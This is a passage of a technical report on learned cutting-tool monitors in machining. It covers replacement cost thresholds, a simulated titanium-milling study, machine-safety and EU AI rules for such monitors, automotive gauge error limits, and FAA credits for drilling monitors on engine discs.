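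The reason is that the shop will pay for the planned change anyway. By changing now instead of a minute later, it loses only one minute of tool life. Koutas and Straub value that minute at the long-run average cost per minute, which is €0.97 in the example with a €100 failure cost. Waiting risks the extra cost of a failure, which is €100 − €10 = €90. Changing now is therefore cheaper when the chance of failure in the next minute exceeds roughly

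€0.97 / €90 = 1.1%

The simple ratio would give a threshold of €10 / €100 = 10%, which allows about nine times as much risk. The lower threshold follows the same cost-loss rule as before, except that C now counts only what the shop loses by changing the tool early. If the next opportunity to change the tool is six minutes away, changing it now gives up six minutes of tool life, and the threshold rises to about 6%.

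Koutas and Straub compared their rule with others on simulated components and simulated aircraft-engine data, not on cutting tools. Their rule performed about as well as rules whose settings they had optimised on failure data, and it was less prone to overfitting when failure data were scarce, as they usually are in machining.

Uncertainty in the estimate also makes the shop change earlier. Clarkson and colleagues compared their turning-tool monitor with a reference model that had seen each tool's full history. With regular inspections, the monitor replaced all three test tools one measurement step before the reference did. With inspections chosen by risk, it replaced two tools one step early and the third two steps early. The monitor had less information, so its forecasts were more spread out, and a wider spread puts more probability beyond the roughness limit. (Their printed formula for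 the cost of an early change charges for the share of tool life used rather than the share wasted. Unless this is a misprint, it casts some doubt on the 37% saving.)

### A simulated comparison in titanium milling

Colantonio, Moroncini and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Environmental Assessment of Tool Replacement Strategies*, compared scheduled tool changes with changes based on an imperfect monitor. They simulated a medium-sized CNC machine milling parts from the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V. They drew each tool's life from a Weibull distribution, and its wear grew slowly at first and then faster. A part counted as scrap if the tool's flank wear was above 300 micrometres when the part was finished. The monitor's wear estimates had a mean error of 15%.

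The team optimised three strategies. The first changes the tool after a fixed cutting time. The second changes it when estimated wear reaches a trigger, but only between parts. The third also uses a wear trigger but can change the tool at any minute, even partway through a part.

| Strategy | Best setting | Cost per good part | Scrapped parts a month | Cost saving | Carbon saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
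| Fixed time | 19 minutes | €16.20 | 1,289 | – | – |
| Wear estimate, between parts | 210 micrometres | €15.64 | 720 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Wear estimate, at any minute | 250 micrometres | €14.80 | 405 | 8.7% | 8.1% |

The abstract swaps the last two percentages, giving 8.7% for carbon and 8.1% for cost. The figures above match the paper's results table and the team's conference summary, *Joint Cost and Environmental Assessment of Tool Replacement Strategies* (2026).

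Most of the saving came from making less scrap. Changing tools at any minute cut scrapped parts by 69%, and changing them only between parts cut scrapped parts by 44%. The result suggests that a monitor need not be very accurate to do better than changing tools on a fixed schedule. The saving also depended heavily on how soon the machine could act on the estimate, and it more than doubled when the machine did not have to finish the part first. Equeter and colleagues note that a shop usually has to wait for the end of a machining cycle unless the tool breaks.

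### Why the trigger lies below the limit

Both triggers are well below the 300 micrometres at which a part becomes scrap. If the monitor's readings follow a bell curve around the true wear, with the same 15% mean error, the chances for a single reading are as follows.

| Trigger | Chance that a tool at 300 micrometres reads below the trigger | Chance that a tool at 200 micrometres reads above it |
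|---|---|---|
| 300 micrometres | 50% | 0.4% |
| 250 micrometres | 19% | 9% |
| 210 micrometres | 6% | 40% |

If the trigger equals the limit, the monitor fails to flag half of the tools that have just reached the limit. Lowering the trigger to 210 micrometres cuts that share to 6%, but the shop then changes many tools that still have considerable life left. The gap between trigger and limit is a safety margin, and it is worth widening until the next micrometre costs more in tools than it saves in scrap.

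The margin is larger when the machine can change tools only between parts, for two reasons. First, the tool has to last through the next part, so the margin must also cover the wear from that part. Second, a monitor that can act every minute gets many readings of the same tool, any of which may be too high by chance. With a trigger of 210 micrometres, it would cause many early changes, so its best trigger is higher and its margin smaller.

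A forecast can replace part of the margin. The tungsten study used a sensor in the tool holder to record how much the cutter bent, and trained a neural network to predict the signal for the next pass. A classifier then judged the tool's future condition from that prediction. With such a forecast, a shop can estimate whether the tool will survive the next pass instead of allowing a fixed margin for it.

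A more accurate estimate also needs less margin. With a mean error of 5% instead of 15%, a trigger of 270 micrometres would miss a tool at the limit as rarely as the 210-micrometre trigger does in the table. Fraunhofer IPT has built a microscope into a milling machine to photograph the tool between machining steps, and software measures the wear from the pictures. Such a system could also check a tool whose estimate is close to the trigger. After one cutter's 18th pass, for example, Chen and colleagues' monitor gave its most probable class, early-stage wear, a probability of only 0.55 and issued a request for a measurement.

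The limit may also need to be lower than 300 micrometres. Equeter and colleagues cite research on a titanium composite in which rapid wear started at 150 micrometres, and a study of hardened steel in which 200 micrometres gave the best surface. Chen and colleagues leave the replacement threshold to each shop's criteria.

### How the simulation's prices affect its result

Colantonio and colleagues describe the parts as high-value, but they cost a scrapped part at about €8, the price of the raw metal, while a tool costs €40. At those prices, a shop should change its tools late. With €40 for a planned change and €48 for a failure, the age-replacement formula gives a best interval of 21 minutes for the tools in the earlier example, which is longer than their average life. The 19 minutes in the simulation also reflects the low scrap cost. If a scrapped part cost €400, the formula would give about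 12 minutes.

Assuming a low scrap price therefore makes all three settings change tools too late when the part is valuable. It probably also makes monitoring look less useful than it is. At the published settings, each €100 added to the price of a scrapped part would add €128,900 to the shop's monthly costs with fixed times, €72,000 with changes between parts and €40,500 with changes at any minute. A real shop would respond by changing its tools earlier, so the gap between fixed times and the other two would grow by less than these figures imply, but it should still grow at first.

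Leaving out stops for false alarms biases the results in the opposite direction. The simulation includes the cost of the tool life wasted by an early change, but not the cost of machine downtime or the operator's check. The team acknowledges in its conference summary that the model does not capture false alarms, downtime or the cost of the monitoring equipment. If early changes cost more, the best triggers would move up towards 300 micrometres, and monitoring would save less.

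Such costs could easily cancel the saving, which is €0.56 per part for changes between parts and €1.40 for changes at any minute. If a needless stop costs €6, about the cost of six minutes on the bracket machine, one needless stop in every 11 parts would cancel the first saving and one in every four would cancel the second. Changing a tool partway through a part may also mark a finished surface, and the simulation does not count such parts as scrap.

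The simulation also leaves out machine time and labour, so the tool makes up about 41% of the cost of a part. Modern Machine Shop's *Cutting costs with cutting tools* reports a survey by Sandvik Coromant in which the tool accounted for 3% on average. Sandvik Coromant sells tools and benefits if buyers worry less about their price, but 41% is still unusually high. If the same tool cost were 3% of the total, each part would cost about €220, and the €1.40 saving would be 0.6% of that instead of 8.7%. But a scrapped part would also have cost far more than €8 to make, so preventing scrap would be worth much more.

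The 15% error is close to the best that Colantonio and colleagues cite from recent studies. A monitor used on a new material or at a new spindle speed may be much less accurate, and its errors may all be in the same direction. If it underestimates wear by 30% on every tool, it will estimate 210 micrometres for a tool with 300 micrometres of wear, and a tool change triggered at an estimate of 250 would not happen until the true wear reached about 357 micrometres.

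## What machine-safety, AI and quality rules require of a learned tool monitor

A shop can choose its own wear trigger and alarm threshold if a wrong choice would only cost it money. If an error could injure someone at the machine, safety rules restrict that choice. Which rules apply depends mainly on whether a monitor failure would immediately endanger a person.

ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines it as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk, without requiring the increase to be immediate. Under either definition, a tool monitor has a safety function only if it is part of what protects people from the machine.

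Neither definition covers the people who later use the finished part. The drill damage that led to the Pensacola accident endangered nobody at the drilling machine, but it killed two passengers more than six years later. Aviation rules deal with that kind of harm.

### When a miss endangers someone at the machine

A monitor that only advises the operator to change a worn tool has no safety function, because if it misses one, the shop makes bad parts but the machine's closed door still protects the operator.

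The same usually holds for a monitor that stops the spindle after a tool breaks, if the machine's guard can contain the fragments. The stop protects the workpiece, the spindle and the remaining teeth. If the monitor fails, the guard still protects the operator.

Such a monitor also could not protect the operator from the first fragment. A tip that breaks off the rim of a 50 mm cutter at 20,000 revolutions per minute leaves at about 52 metres per second and crosses half a metre in about 10 milliseconds. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the spindle current took at least a second to show a simulated break. To protect a person, a monitor would have to recognise a cracked tool before it broke.

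A tool monitor has a safety function when people rely on it for protection. A manufacturer might fit a thinner window because the monitor should stop the spindle before a cracked cutter flies apart. An operator might leave the door open to watch a difficult cut and trust the monitor to give a warning. In both cases, a miss leaves a person in the path of a fragment with nothing else to stop it.

### What guards have to withstand

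ISO 16090-1 covers milling machines and machining centres, and ISO 23125 covers turning machines. Both rely on the guard to stop ejected objects and include impact tests in which a laboratory fires a steel projectile at a sample of the guard or window. The projectile represents a piece of a tool in the milling test and a chuck jaw in the turning test. The jaws grip the spinning workpiece, and each is much heavier than a cutting insert. A tool monitor would not normally detect a loose jaw, so a lathe needs a strong guard however well its monitor works.

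Cutting fluid gradually weakens the polycarbonate that most machine makers use for windows, so a window that passed the test when new may later fail to hold a fragment. A shop that relies on the guard has to replace its windows in time.

Both standards allow some work with the door open, such as setting up a job, but only in special operating modes that limit spindle and axis speeds. In these modes the operator typically also has to hold down a switch to keep the machine moving. A fragment's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at a tenth of the normal spindle speed it carries a hundredth of the energy. The low speed protects the operator whether or not the monitor works.

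The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets the same priorities. A manufacturer must first remove hazards by design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. If a part could still break up, the manufacturer must mount, position or guard it so that any fragments are contained. A monitor that misses some tool breaks leaves this risk in place, so it seems unlikely to justify a weaker guard.

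### Limits on dangerous failures per hour

If a monitor has a safety function, engineers have to show how reliable that function is. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 62061, for machinery, use safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. Each performance level or SIL limits the average chance of a dangerous failure per hour.

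Under ISO 13849-1, the designer chooses the required performance level based on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. A flying fragment can cause a serious injury and nobody can dodge it, so the required level is d if people are seldom exposed and e if they often are.

Suppose a machine has one dangerous break per 100 hours, meaning a break that would injure someone if the monitor missed it. With a miss rate of 5%, the rate of dangerous misses is

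0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per hour, or 5 in 10,000

That is about one a year on a machine that runs a single shift. The limit for level d is 1 in a million per hour, 500 times lower. The last column of the table shows the highest miss rate that would fit each level.

| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Highest miss rate with one dangerous break per 100 hours |
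|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| b | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| c | 1 | 3 in a million | 0.03% |
| d | 2 | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| e | 3 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001% |

A 5% miss rate is too high even for performance level a. On the bell curves used earlier to set alarm thresholds, cutting the miss rate to 0.01% would raise the false alarm rate to 67%, so the monitor would stop about two in three good operations.

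This calculation is only an illustration, because the standards' hourly limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor cable or a relay that sticks. Engineers can estimate how often these happen from component data. A classifier's misjudgement is a systematic fault, meaning that it comes from the design and recurs under the same conditions. If the training data included no soft aluminium, the monitor may miss every break in soft aluminium even when all its hardware works.

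The standards control systematic faults by regulating how engineers specify, review, test and change a system, and do not assign these faults an hourly failure rate. A supplier could therefore build a monitor whose sensors and electronics reach level d but whose classifier still misses 5% of breaks. A buyer who sees "level d" on a data sheet should ask whether it describes the electronics or the detection of broken tools.

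IEC 61508 gives little guidance on learned software. Its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, but that entry covers software that repairs its own errors, not classifiers that detect hazards.

### Guidance on learned safety functions

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) addressed the gap in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Technical reports set no requirements, so nobody can certify a monitor against this one. The report sorts uses of AI by how closely they are connected to a safety function.

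| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for tool monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety function | The monitor's warning is what protects an operator at an open door |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function but does not run in it | A learned model helps choose a fixed force limit for a conventional monitor |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The shop trusts the monitor and runs tools longer, so more of them break against the guard |
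| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | The monitor only writes wear estimates to a report, and the shop changes tools on a schedule |

Level C is easy to overlook. It applies to a monitor that stops the spindle behind a strong guard, which has no safety function but can still change how often the guard is needed.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A short decision tree that an engineer can check line by line might belong in class I. A neural network that monitors tools by their vibration would probably be in class II at best, because nobody can tell from its weights which tool breaks it will miss.

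One remedy in the report is a conventional function that supervises the learned one. In a tool monitor, this could be a fixed force limit that stops the spindle whatever the classifier decides. If the classifier misses 5% of breaks, the force limit misses 10%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of breaks get past both. With one dangerous break per 100 hours, the rate of dangerous misses falls to 5 in 100,000 per hour, which meets level a but not level b. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because soft material or a shared faulty sensor could make both miss the same break.

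ISO and IEC have also been working on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements that a supplier can claim to meet, though it has less standing than a full international standard. In the European Union, a machine that meets a standard is legally presumed safe only if the standard is harmonised, meaning that the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

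### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in December 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, but products placed on the market under the directive before then may stay on sale.

Most manufacturers of metal-cutting machines can assess their own products. The regulation lists categories of machinery that need a stricter procedure, such as vehicle lifts, some presses and some woodworking saws. Ordinary lathes and milling machines are not on the list, but two entries could bring in a learned monitor:

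- safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", when a supplier sells them separately
- machines with such systems built in, although the stricter procedure then covers only those systems.

For both, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The entries do not cover a monitor that only protects parts and tools, however it learns, because it has no safety function.

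The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A monitor that keeps learning from a shop's own cuts after delivery clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a classifier that the supplier trained once and then froze also does. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that most machine-learning models in use are frozen, so the question matters to most suppliers.

The narrower reading, which excludes frozen classifiers, fits the regulation's wording better, because the rules on risk assessment refer to an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen classifier does not evolve in use. The broader reading also has some support. One of the regulation's grounds for strict assessment is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies, and this applies to frozen classifiers too, because freezing a classifier does not remove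 its weakness on new materials and speeds. Until the EU settles the point, a supplier whose frozen monitor protects people would be safer to involve a notified body.

The regulation also sets technical requirements for control systems, some specifically for self-evolving machines. Several would affect a monitor with a safety function.

- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard. A monitor could not raise its own alarm threshold to reduce false alarms if that let dangerous breaks through.
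- Protective devices must not be easy to bypass. Operators could not simply switch the monitor off, as many did in the 1990s.
- If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the machine must stop or refuse to start, so a dead sensor cannot count as a good tool.
- A self-evolving machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

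The rules on settings and bypassing make false alarms more expensive when a monitor protects people. The shop can't tune it to its own costs or switch it off at night, as it could with a monitor used only to save parts. It has to accept the false alarms or protect people another way, such as with a stronger guard.

None of these requirements sets an acceptable miss rate. Under the text, errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations", which is stricter than allowing a certain rate of misses. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. A classifier with a known miss rate would therefore need another safeguard to keep its misses from hurting anyone.

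### When the AI Act treats a monitor as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or itself a regulated product, and if the law requires a third party to assess the product. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), written before the latest amendment, explains that the aim is to cover AI that affects the safety of regulated products while sparing low-risk ones.

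*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the first condition. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A monitor that only advises on tool changes or reduces scrap should therefore fall outside the high-risk class.

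The new definition of a safety component also mentions danger to property, so it could cover a monitor that protects an expensive spindle from tool breaks. A monitor that protects only property probably still doesn't meet the second condition, because the Machinery Regulation defines its safety components by danger to persons and so doesn't require a third-party assessment for it. For a monitor that does protect people, the outcome again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

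Even a high-risk monitor will not have to meet most of the Act's requirements directly, because the amendment moved machinery to a separate list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, notes that lawmakers introduced this change at short notice and that it remained contentious for a long time.

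| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including its rules on self-evolving systems |
| 2 August 2027 | The original date for the AI Act's high-risk rules on products, no longer in force |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules on products apply, and the Commission's AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

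The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, likewise has the Act taking full effect in 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade union officials, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until August 2028. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Manufacturers can already use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

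Their concern is fair, but the high-risk rules for AI in other products also start in August 2028, so moving machinery to the separate list did not itself cause the delay. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning systems apply well before then. The move's more lasting effect is that workers' protection now depends on what the Commission writes.

The Commission's text must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. A tool monitor can have high accuracy even if it never raises an alarm. Buyers would learn much more from a miss rate at a stated false alarm rate, for named materials and cutting conditions.

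### Error rates in quality rules

Quality rules in the car industry do set error rates. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade association, publishes a measurement-systems manual that covers gauges giving only a pass or fail result. To test such a gauge, several inspectors use it to judge the same good and bad parts repeatedly, and the shop compares their results with the parts' known condition. These are the limits usually quoted from the manual's 2010 fourth edition.

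| Verdict | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Up to 2% | Up to 5% |
| Marginal | Up to 5% | Up to 10% |
| Unacceptable | Above 5% | Above 10% |

The manual was written for checks on parts, not tools. IATF 16949, the car industry's quality standard, requires such a study for each inspection system in the control plan, the document that lists how a supplier checks its parts. The rule would apply to a tool monitor if a supplier listed it there, for example to replace a gauge that checks for missing holes. Customers can approve other criteria.

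Under these limits, the monitor from the earlier examples, with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would be marginal. The cheapest settings for the pump housing and the engine part would both be unacceptable. The pump housing setting has a miss rate of 21%. The engine part setting has a miss rate of about 2%, but its false alarm rate is 11%. Both shops would have to use a more expensive setting to pass.

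Fixed limits do have a practical advantage, because a car maker that buys parts from hundreds of suppliers can check one pair of numbers but cannot easily check each supplier's estimate of its own costs. But the limits still imply a cost for a miss relative to a stop. If the monitor's scores for good and bad items follow bell curves of equal width and 1.5% of items are bad, 2% misses and 5% false alarms are the cheapest combination only if a missed bad item costs about 140 times as much as a stop. If 20% of items are bad, the ratio is about 10.

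The limit on misses is also hard to check with a small test. In the manual's worked example, three inspectors each judged 50 parts three times. Sixteen of the parts were bad, so each inspector had 48 chances to miss one. A single miss is 2.1%, so only a perfect score would be acceptable. The two best inspectors each missed 3 of 48, or 6.3%, which is unacceptable by the manual's own limits. Even a perfect score would not prove much, because an inspector with a true miss rate of 5% would get one about 9% of the time if the 48 judgements were independent.

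ISO 17359, the general standard on condition monitoring of machines, is closer in subject to tool monitoring but sets no required error rates. It describes a procedure in which the user weighs costs and benefits, identifies which machines matter most and how they fail, chooses what to measure, records a baseline and sets alarm criteria. The criteria should give the earliest possible indication of a fault and be refined with experience.

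Trying to detect a fault as early as possible favours a low alarm threshold, which gives more false alarms at first. A low threshold suits a bearing that takes weeks to fail, because an engineer can repeat the measurement before stopping the machine. It suits slow tool wear for the same reason, but not tool breakage.

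## How aircraft engine rules put a number on tool monitoring

Aircraft engine rules cover critical rotating parts, such as the discs and hubs that carry an engine's blades, which can break years after machining and throw high-energy fragments out of the engine. For holes in these parts, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance of Hole Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors* (2009), advisory circular AC 33.70-2, gives tool monitoring a numerical value. An engine maker calculates the chance that a disc will burst and may divide the result by a larger number if it monitors the drilling. The circular describes one accepted way to meet a binding rule, and engine makers can propose others.

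### The chance that a hole makes the disc burst

Engine makers traditionally retire a disc before it reaches the number of flights at which a crack should start. That works only if the disc was sound when new, which the Pensacola hub was not. The circular adds a second calculation, a damage-tolerance assessment, which assumes that a few discs leave the factory with damaged holes.

1. Engineers estimate how often drilling leaves damage of a given depth. In metric units, the circular's curve for the chance of damage deeper than x millimetres, per square centimetre of hole wall, is 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ × exp(−2.42x). Holes shorter than their own diameter get one twenty-fifth of this rate.
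2. They treat each damaged spot as a sharp crack that grows from the first flight, and calculate how many flights it needs to break the disc.
3. They subtract the cracks that inspectors should find when the engine is in the workshop.
4. They add up the remaining risk over all the holes and compare it with a target.

The curve comes from cracks that engine makers found in tests and in service. Engineers worked backwards from each crack's size to the size it must have had at the start.

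The FAA provides a test case that engine makers can use to check their software. It is a titanium disc with 40 holes, each 12.7 mm wide and 25.4 mm long, that has to last 20,000 flights. The holes have about 405 square centimetres of wall, so the curve predicts damage of some depth in about 3.4 discs per 10,000. Makers who ran the case calculated an average of 2.9 bursts per 10,000 discs, so about 85% of the discs assumed to be damaged would burst. Crack inspections at 4,000 and 8,000 flights cut the calculated rate to 1.3 per 10,000.

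The target, in chapter 2 of the circular, is 2 bursts in 100,000 discs over the approved service life. The test disc's burst risk is about 14 times the target without inspections and 6 times with them. The FAA describes the target as a benchmark of relative risk. It is useful for comparing designs and manufacturing methods, but not for predicting how many discs will burst.

### What each control earns

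If a disc misses the target, its maker can redesign it, shorten its life or inspect it more often. The maker can also claim manufacturing credits for controls that make drilling damage less likely.

| Control | Credit |
|---|---|
| Process validation (proof that the process delivers holes as designed) | 5 |
| Honing, or in titanium a light boring cut, to finish the hole | 5 |
| Coolant monitor | 5 |
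| Etch inspection, which uses a chemical to reveal altered metal | 5 |
| Spindle power monitor or feed force monitor | 20 |
| Both power and feed force monitors | 30 |

The maker adds up its credits and divides the chance of a burst by the total. Process validation is mandatory for new products. A power or force monitor earns credit only if it runs during both roughing and finishing and the maker also monitors the coolant.

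The circular's worked example is a set of 32 holes with a burst probability of 5 in 10,000.

| Controls | Total credit | Bursts per 100,000 discs | Meets the target of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 5 | 10 | No |
| Validation, honing, coolant monitor, etch inspection | 20 | 2.5 | No |
| The same, plus a power monitor | 40 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Validation, coolant monitor, power monitor | 30 | 1.67 | Yes |

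This disc needs a total credit of at least 25 to get under the target. A maker can claim at most 20 from the controls in the table without a power or force monitor, so this disc needs one. The test disc needs only about 14.4, so validation, honing and a coolant monitor would be enough.

### What adding the credits assumes

If the controls worked independently, their factors would multiply. The four controls with a factor of 5 would together divide the risk by 625, and adding a power monitor would raise that to 12,500. If all the controls prevented the same damage, only the largest factor would count, and the risk would be divided by 20. Adding the factors gives 40, which is close to the cautious end of this range. That seems sensible because the controls overlap. For instance, honing may remove damage from a worn drill that the monitor missed.

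Because the credits are added, a credit of 20 does not cut the risk by a factor of 20. In the example, the power monitor raises the total from 20 to 40, which halves the risk. If only validation and a coolant monitor are already in place, it raises the total from 10 to 30, which cuts the risk by two thirds. The monitor's credit is therefore worth about as much as catching half to two thirds of the dangerous damage that the other controls miss.

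Every monitor that qualifies also gets the same credit. A power monitor "must be shown to be sensitive to conditions such as worn tools" and loss of coolant, but the circular sets no maximum miss rate. A monitor that misses 5% of dangerous holes and one that misses 30% would both get a credit of 20 if the FAA accepted both as sensitive.

The FAA bases these credits on the experience of several engine makers. Its later *Guidelines to Minimize Manufacturing Induced Anomalies in Critical Rotating Parts* (2023), the 2022 revision of guidance that experts from engine makers wrote with the agency, shows how the industry worked out similar credits for blade slots, the grooves in a disc's rim that hold the blades. The experts went through past incidents and listed the controls that might have prevented each one. A fracture counted as 1, a crack as 0.1 and damage without a crack as 0.01, with less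 weight for places where a break is less likely to throw fragments out of the engine. They split each incident's score equally among the listed controls, so a fracture that four controls might have prevented gave each 0.25. They then scaled the totals so that process validation scored 5, as it does for holes, and settled the final values in a discussion that also aimed to promote better manufacturing methods.

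The credits are therefore partly expert judgement and partly an incentive, and nobody should read them as measured detection rates.

The FAA's *Damage Tolerance of Axial Blade Slot Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors*, an undated draft circular numbered AC 33.70-5, applies the same method to those slots. The target is again 2 in 100,000, but the credit for process monitoring is only 10, and to get it the maker also has to monitor the cutting fluid and validate the machine, tooling and set-up. In the draft's example of a disc with 100 slots, a total credit of 20 without process monitoring gives 2.25 bursts in 100,000, just over the target. With process monitoring, the total credit is 30 and the result is 1.3. Part of the improvement comes from counting fewer slots in the calculation, 91 instead of 95. The draft allows this for makers with automated controls because an automated process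 is less likely to spoil many slots separately.

### False alarms have no limit

Neither credit table sets a false alarm rate. A monitor that stopped the machine at every hole would be perfectly sensitive to worn tools.

The omission makes some sense for a regulator, because a false alarm does not put passengers at risk. The engine maker bears the cost, which can be high because an alarm makes an expensive disc suspect. Suppose a factory drills 32,000 holes a year in 1,000 discs like the one in the circular's example. By the circular's figures, without controls it would drill a hole bad enough to burst a disc about once in two years. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per hole would give 32 false alarms a year. At 5% per hole, with independent errors, about four discs in five would have at least one false alarm.

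Some correct alarms would also occur on sound discs, since a drill can fail without damaging the part, as most of the drills in Volvo's test holes did.

### How engine makers set the limits

The industry guidelines recommend real-time monitoring with automatic shutdown for holes where a risk assessment shows the need. Warning lights and alarms alone are "generally ineffective", because operators often have other work to do while the machine runs. The FAA guidelines also advise shops to change drills after a fixed amount of use, set from wear tests, and not to use the monitor to decide when a drill is due for a change. The monitor is meant to catch exceptional events, such as a broken or badly ground drill or a loss of coolant.

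To set the limits of a power monitor, the shop takes at least three drills at random from its normal supplier and runs each about 25% past its normal change point. If the three power curves agree, the shop uses the highest reading around that point as the reference. If one drill behaves differently, the shop finds out why and tests another. The shop then sets two limits above the reference.

- At the yellow limit, the machine finishes the hole and stops, and the operator changes the drill. The shop sets this limit low enough that finishing the hole will not harm the metal.
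- At the red limit, the machine pulls the drill out at once, and the operator marks the hole.

In the guidelines' example, the yellow limit is 100 millivolts of monitor output above the reference and the red limit is 300 millivolts. The operator reports and records both kinds of alarm.

The power usually has to stay above a limit for 0.5 to 1 second before the alarm goes off, so that brief spikes do not cause false alarms and stop the machine. During this delay, a bad drill that turns at 600 revolutions per minute and advances 0.05 mm per turn cuts 0.25 to 0.5 mm deeper.

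This procedure shows only that the monitor does not flag good drills at these limits. To learn which readings indicate damaged metal, each engine maker has to compare the monitor's output with the condition of the surface for every combination of material and process. An engine maker that does not do this has to set cautious limits.

The guidelines advise setting limits separately for every machine, even among machines of the same model, because each has its own characteristics and maintenance can change them. A shop can sometimes convert limits from one machine to another by comparing their spindle power curves. It also needs new limits when it changes the drill's geometry or the cutting fluid. In nickel, a power monitor works much less well on holes under 7.6 mm wide if the spindle motor is above 22 kilowatts and drives a large gearbox, because turning the gearbox takes far more power than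 cutting the metal.

A shop also has to calibrate the monitor at least once a year and after any work on the spindle. Technicians attach a brake to the spindle, apply known loads and check the readings. If a required monitor is not working, the shop has to move the job to another monitored machine.

### What happens to the part after an alarm

After a red alarm, the shop has a disc with a partly drilled hole and does not know whether the metal is damaged. The FAA guidelines call for a written procedure for such parts, in which at least one engineer and one quality specialist judge any that may not conform and choose from four options.

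- Use the part as it is. The guidelines discourage this if the fault could shorten the part's fatigue life.
- Rework it to the original drawing.
- Repair it in a way that still meets the intent of the design.
- Scrap it.

Some makers save a hole by removing more metal from its wall with the monitor running, which is possible only if the design allows a larger hole. For other holes, reviewers can use the monitor's recording, which helps most when the maker has already linked power readings to surface damage in that material. The shop has to keep the data from such events for the life of the part.

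False alarms could make reviewers complacent, as they do operators. The guidelines warn that an event may still mean damage even if reviewers accepted the same kind of event before.

According to a 2017 industry summary, manufacturing faults introduced after forging caused just under 30% of cracks and similar events in engine rotors, and such events had fallen significantly over the previous decade. The guidelines attribute the fall to better manufacturing methods. These include monitoring, but the summary does not separate its effect from that of honing, better validation or other changes.

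### Tests with worn drills and lost coolant

The FAA also paid for tests of which signals reveal which faults. In *Development of a Process-Monitoring Strategy for Drilling and Broaching Operations*, Veselovac (2017) fitted machines with several sensors and compared normal cuts with faulty ones, some of them deliberate.

| Fault in drilling | Spindle power | Other signals |
|---|---|---|
| Worn drill | Higher throughout the cut | Feed power rises, mostly at the start and end of the hole |
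| Damage at the drill's outer edge | Considerably higher | Feed power and vibration also change |
| Damage at the drill's point | No clear rise | Feed power fluctuates |
| Chips blocking the hole | Fluctuates, with some peaks | Feed power has stronger peaks |
| Sudden loss of coolant | Slightly lower | Pressure falls to zero and vibration grows |
| One of the drill's coolant channels blocked | Slightly higher | Flow halves and pressure rises |

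Power fell when coolant was lost, possibly because hot metal is easier to cut. A monitor that raises an alarm only when power is too high would therefore miss a failure that can overheat the metal. This fits the rule that a power monitor receives credit only when used with a coolant monitor.

The blocked channel would cause a different error in a power monitor, because it raises power only slightly, as ordinary wear does, and the limit has to allow for wear. A coolant monitor would catch this fault too. A chipped drill point is harder to detect, because neither spindle power nor coolant shows it clearly, and feed power, which does, varies from machine to machine.

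Spindle power also misses some faults in broaching. A failed tooth raised the power, but a weak tooth that made the tool chatter and left marks on the surface showed up only in the force and vibration signals. Worn broaches did not need more force than new ones at every point of the stroke. The total energy of the stroke was a better guide to wear, and higher energy was associated with more tensile residual stress in the surface, which tends to pull cracks open.

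These tests show that the faults show up in the signals, which is roughly what the circular's word "sensitive" requires. They do not give miss rates or false alarm rates.

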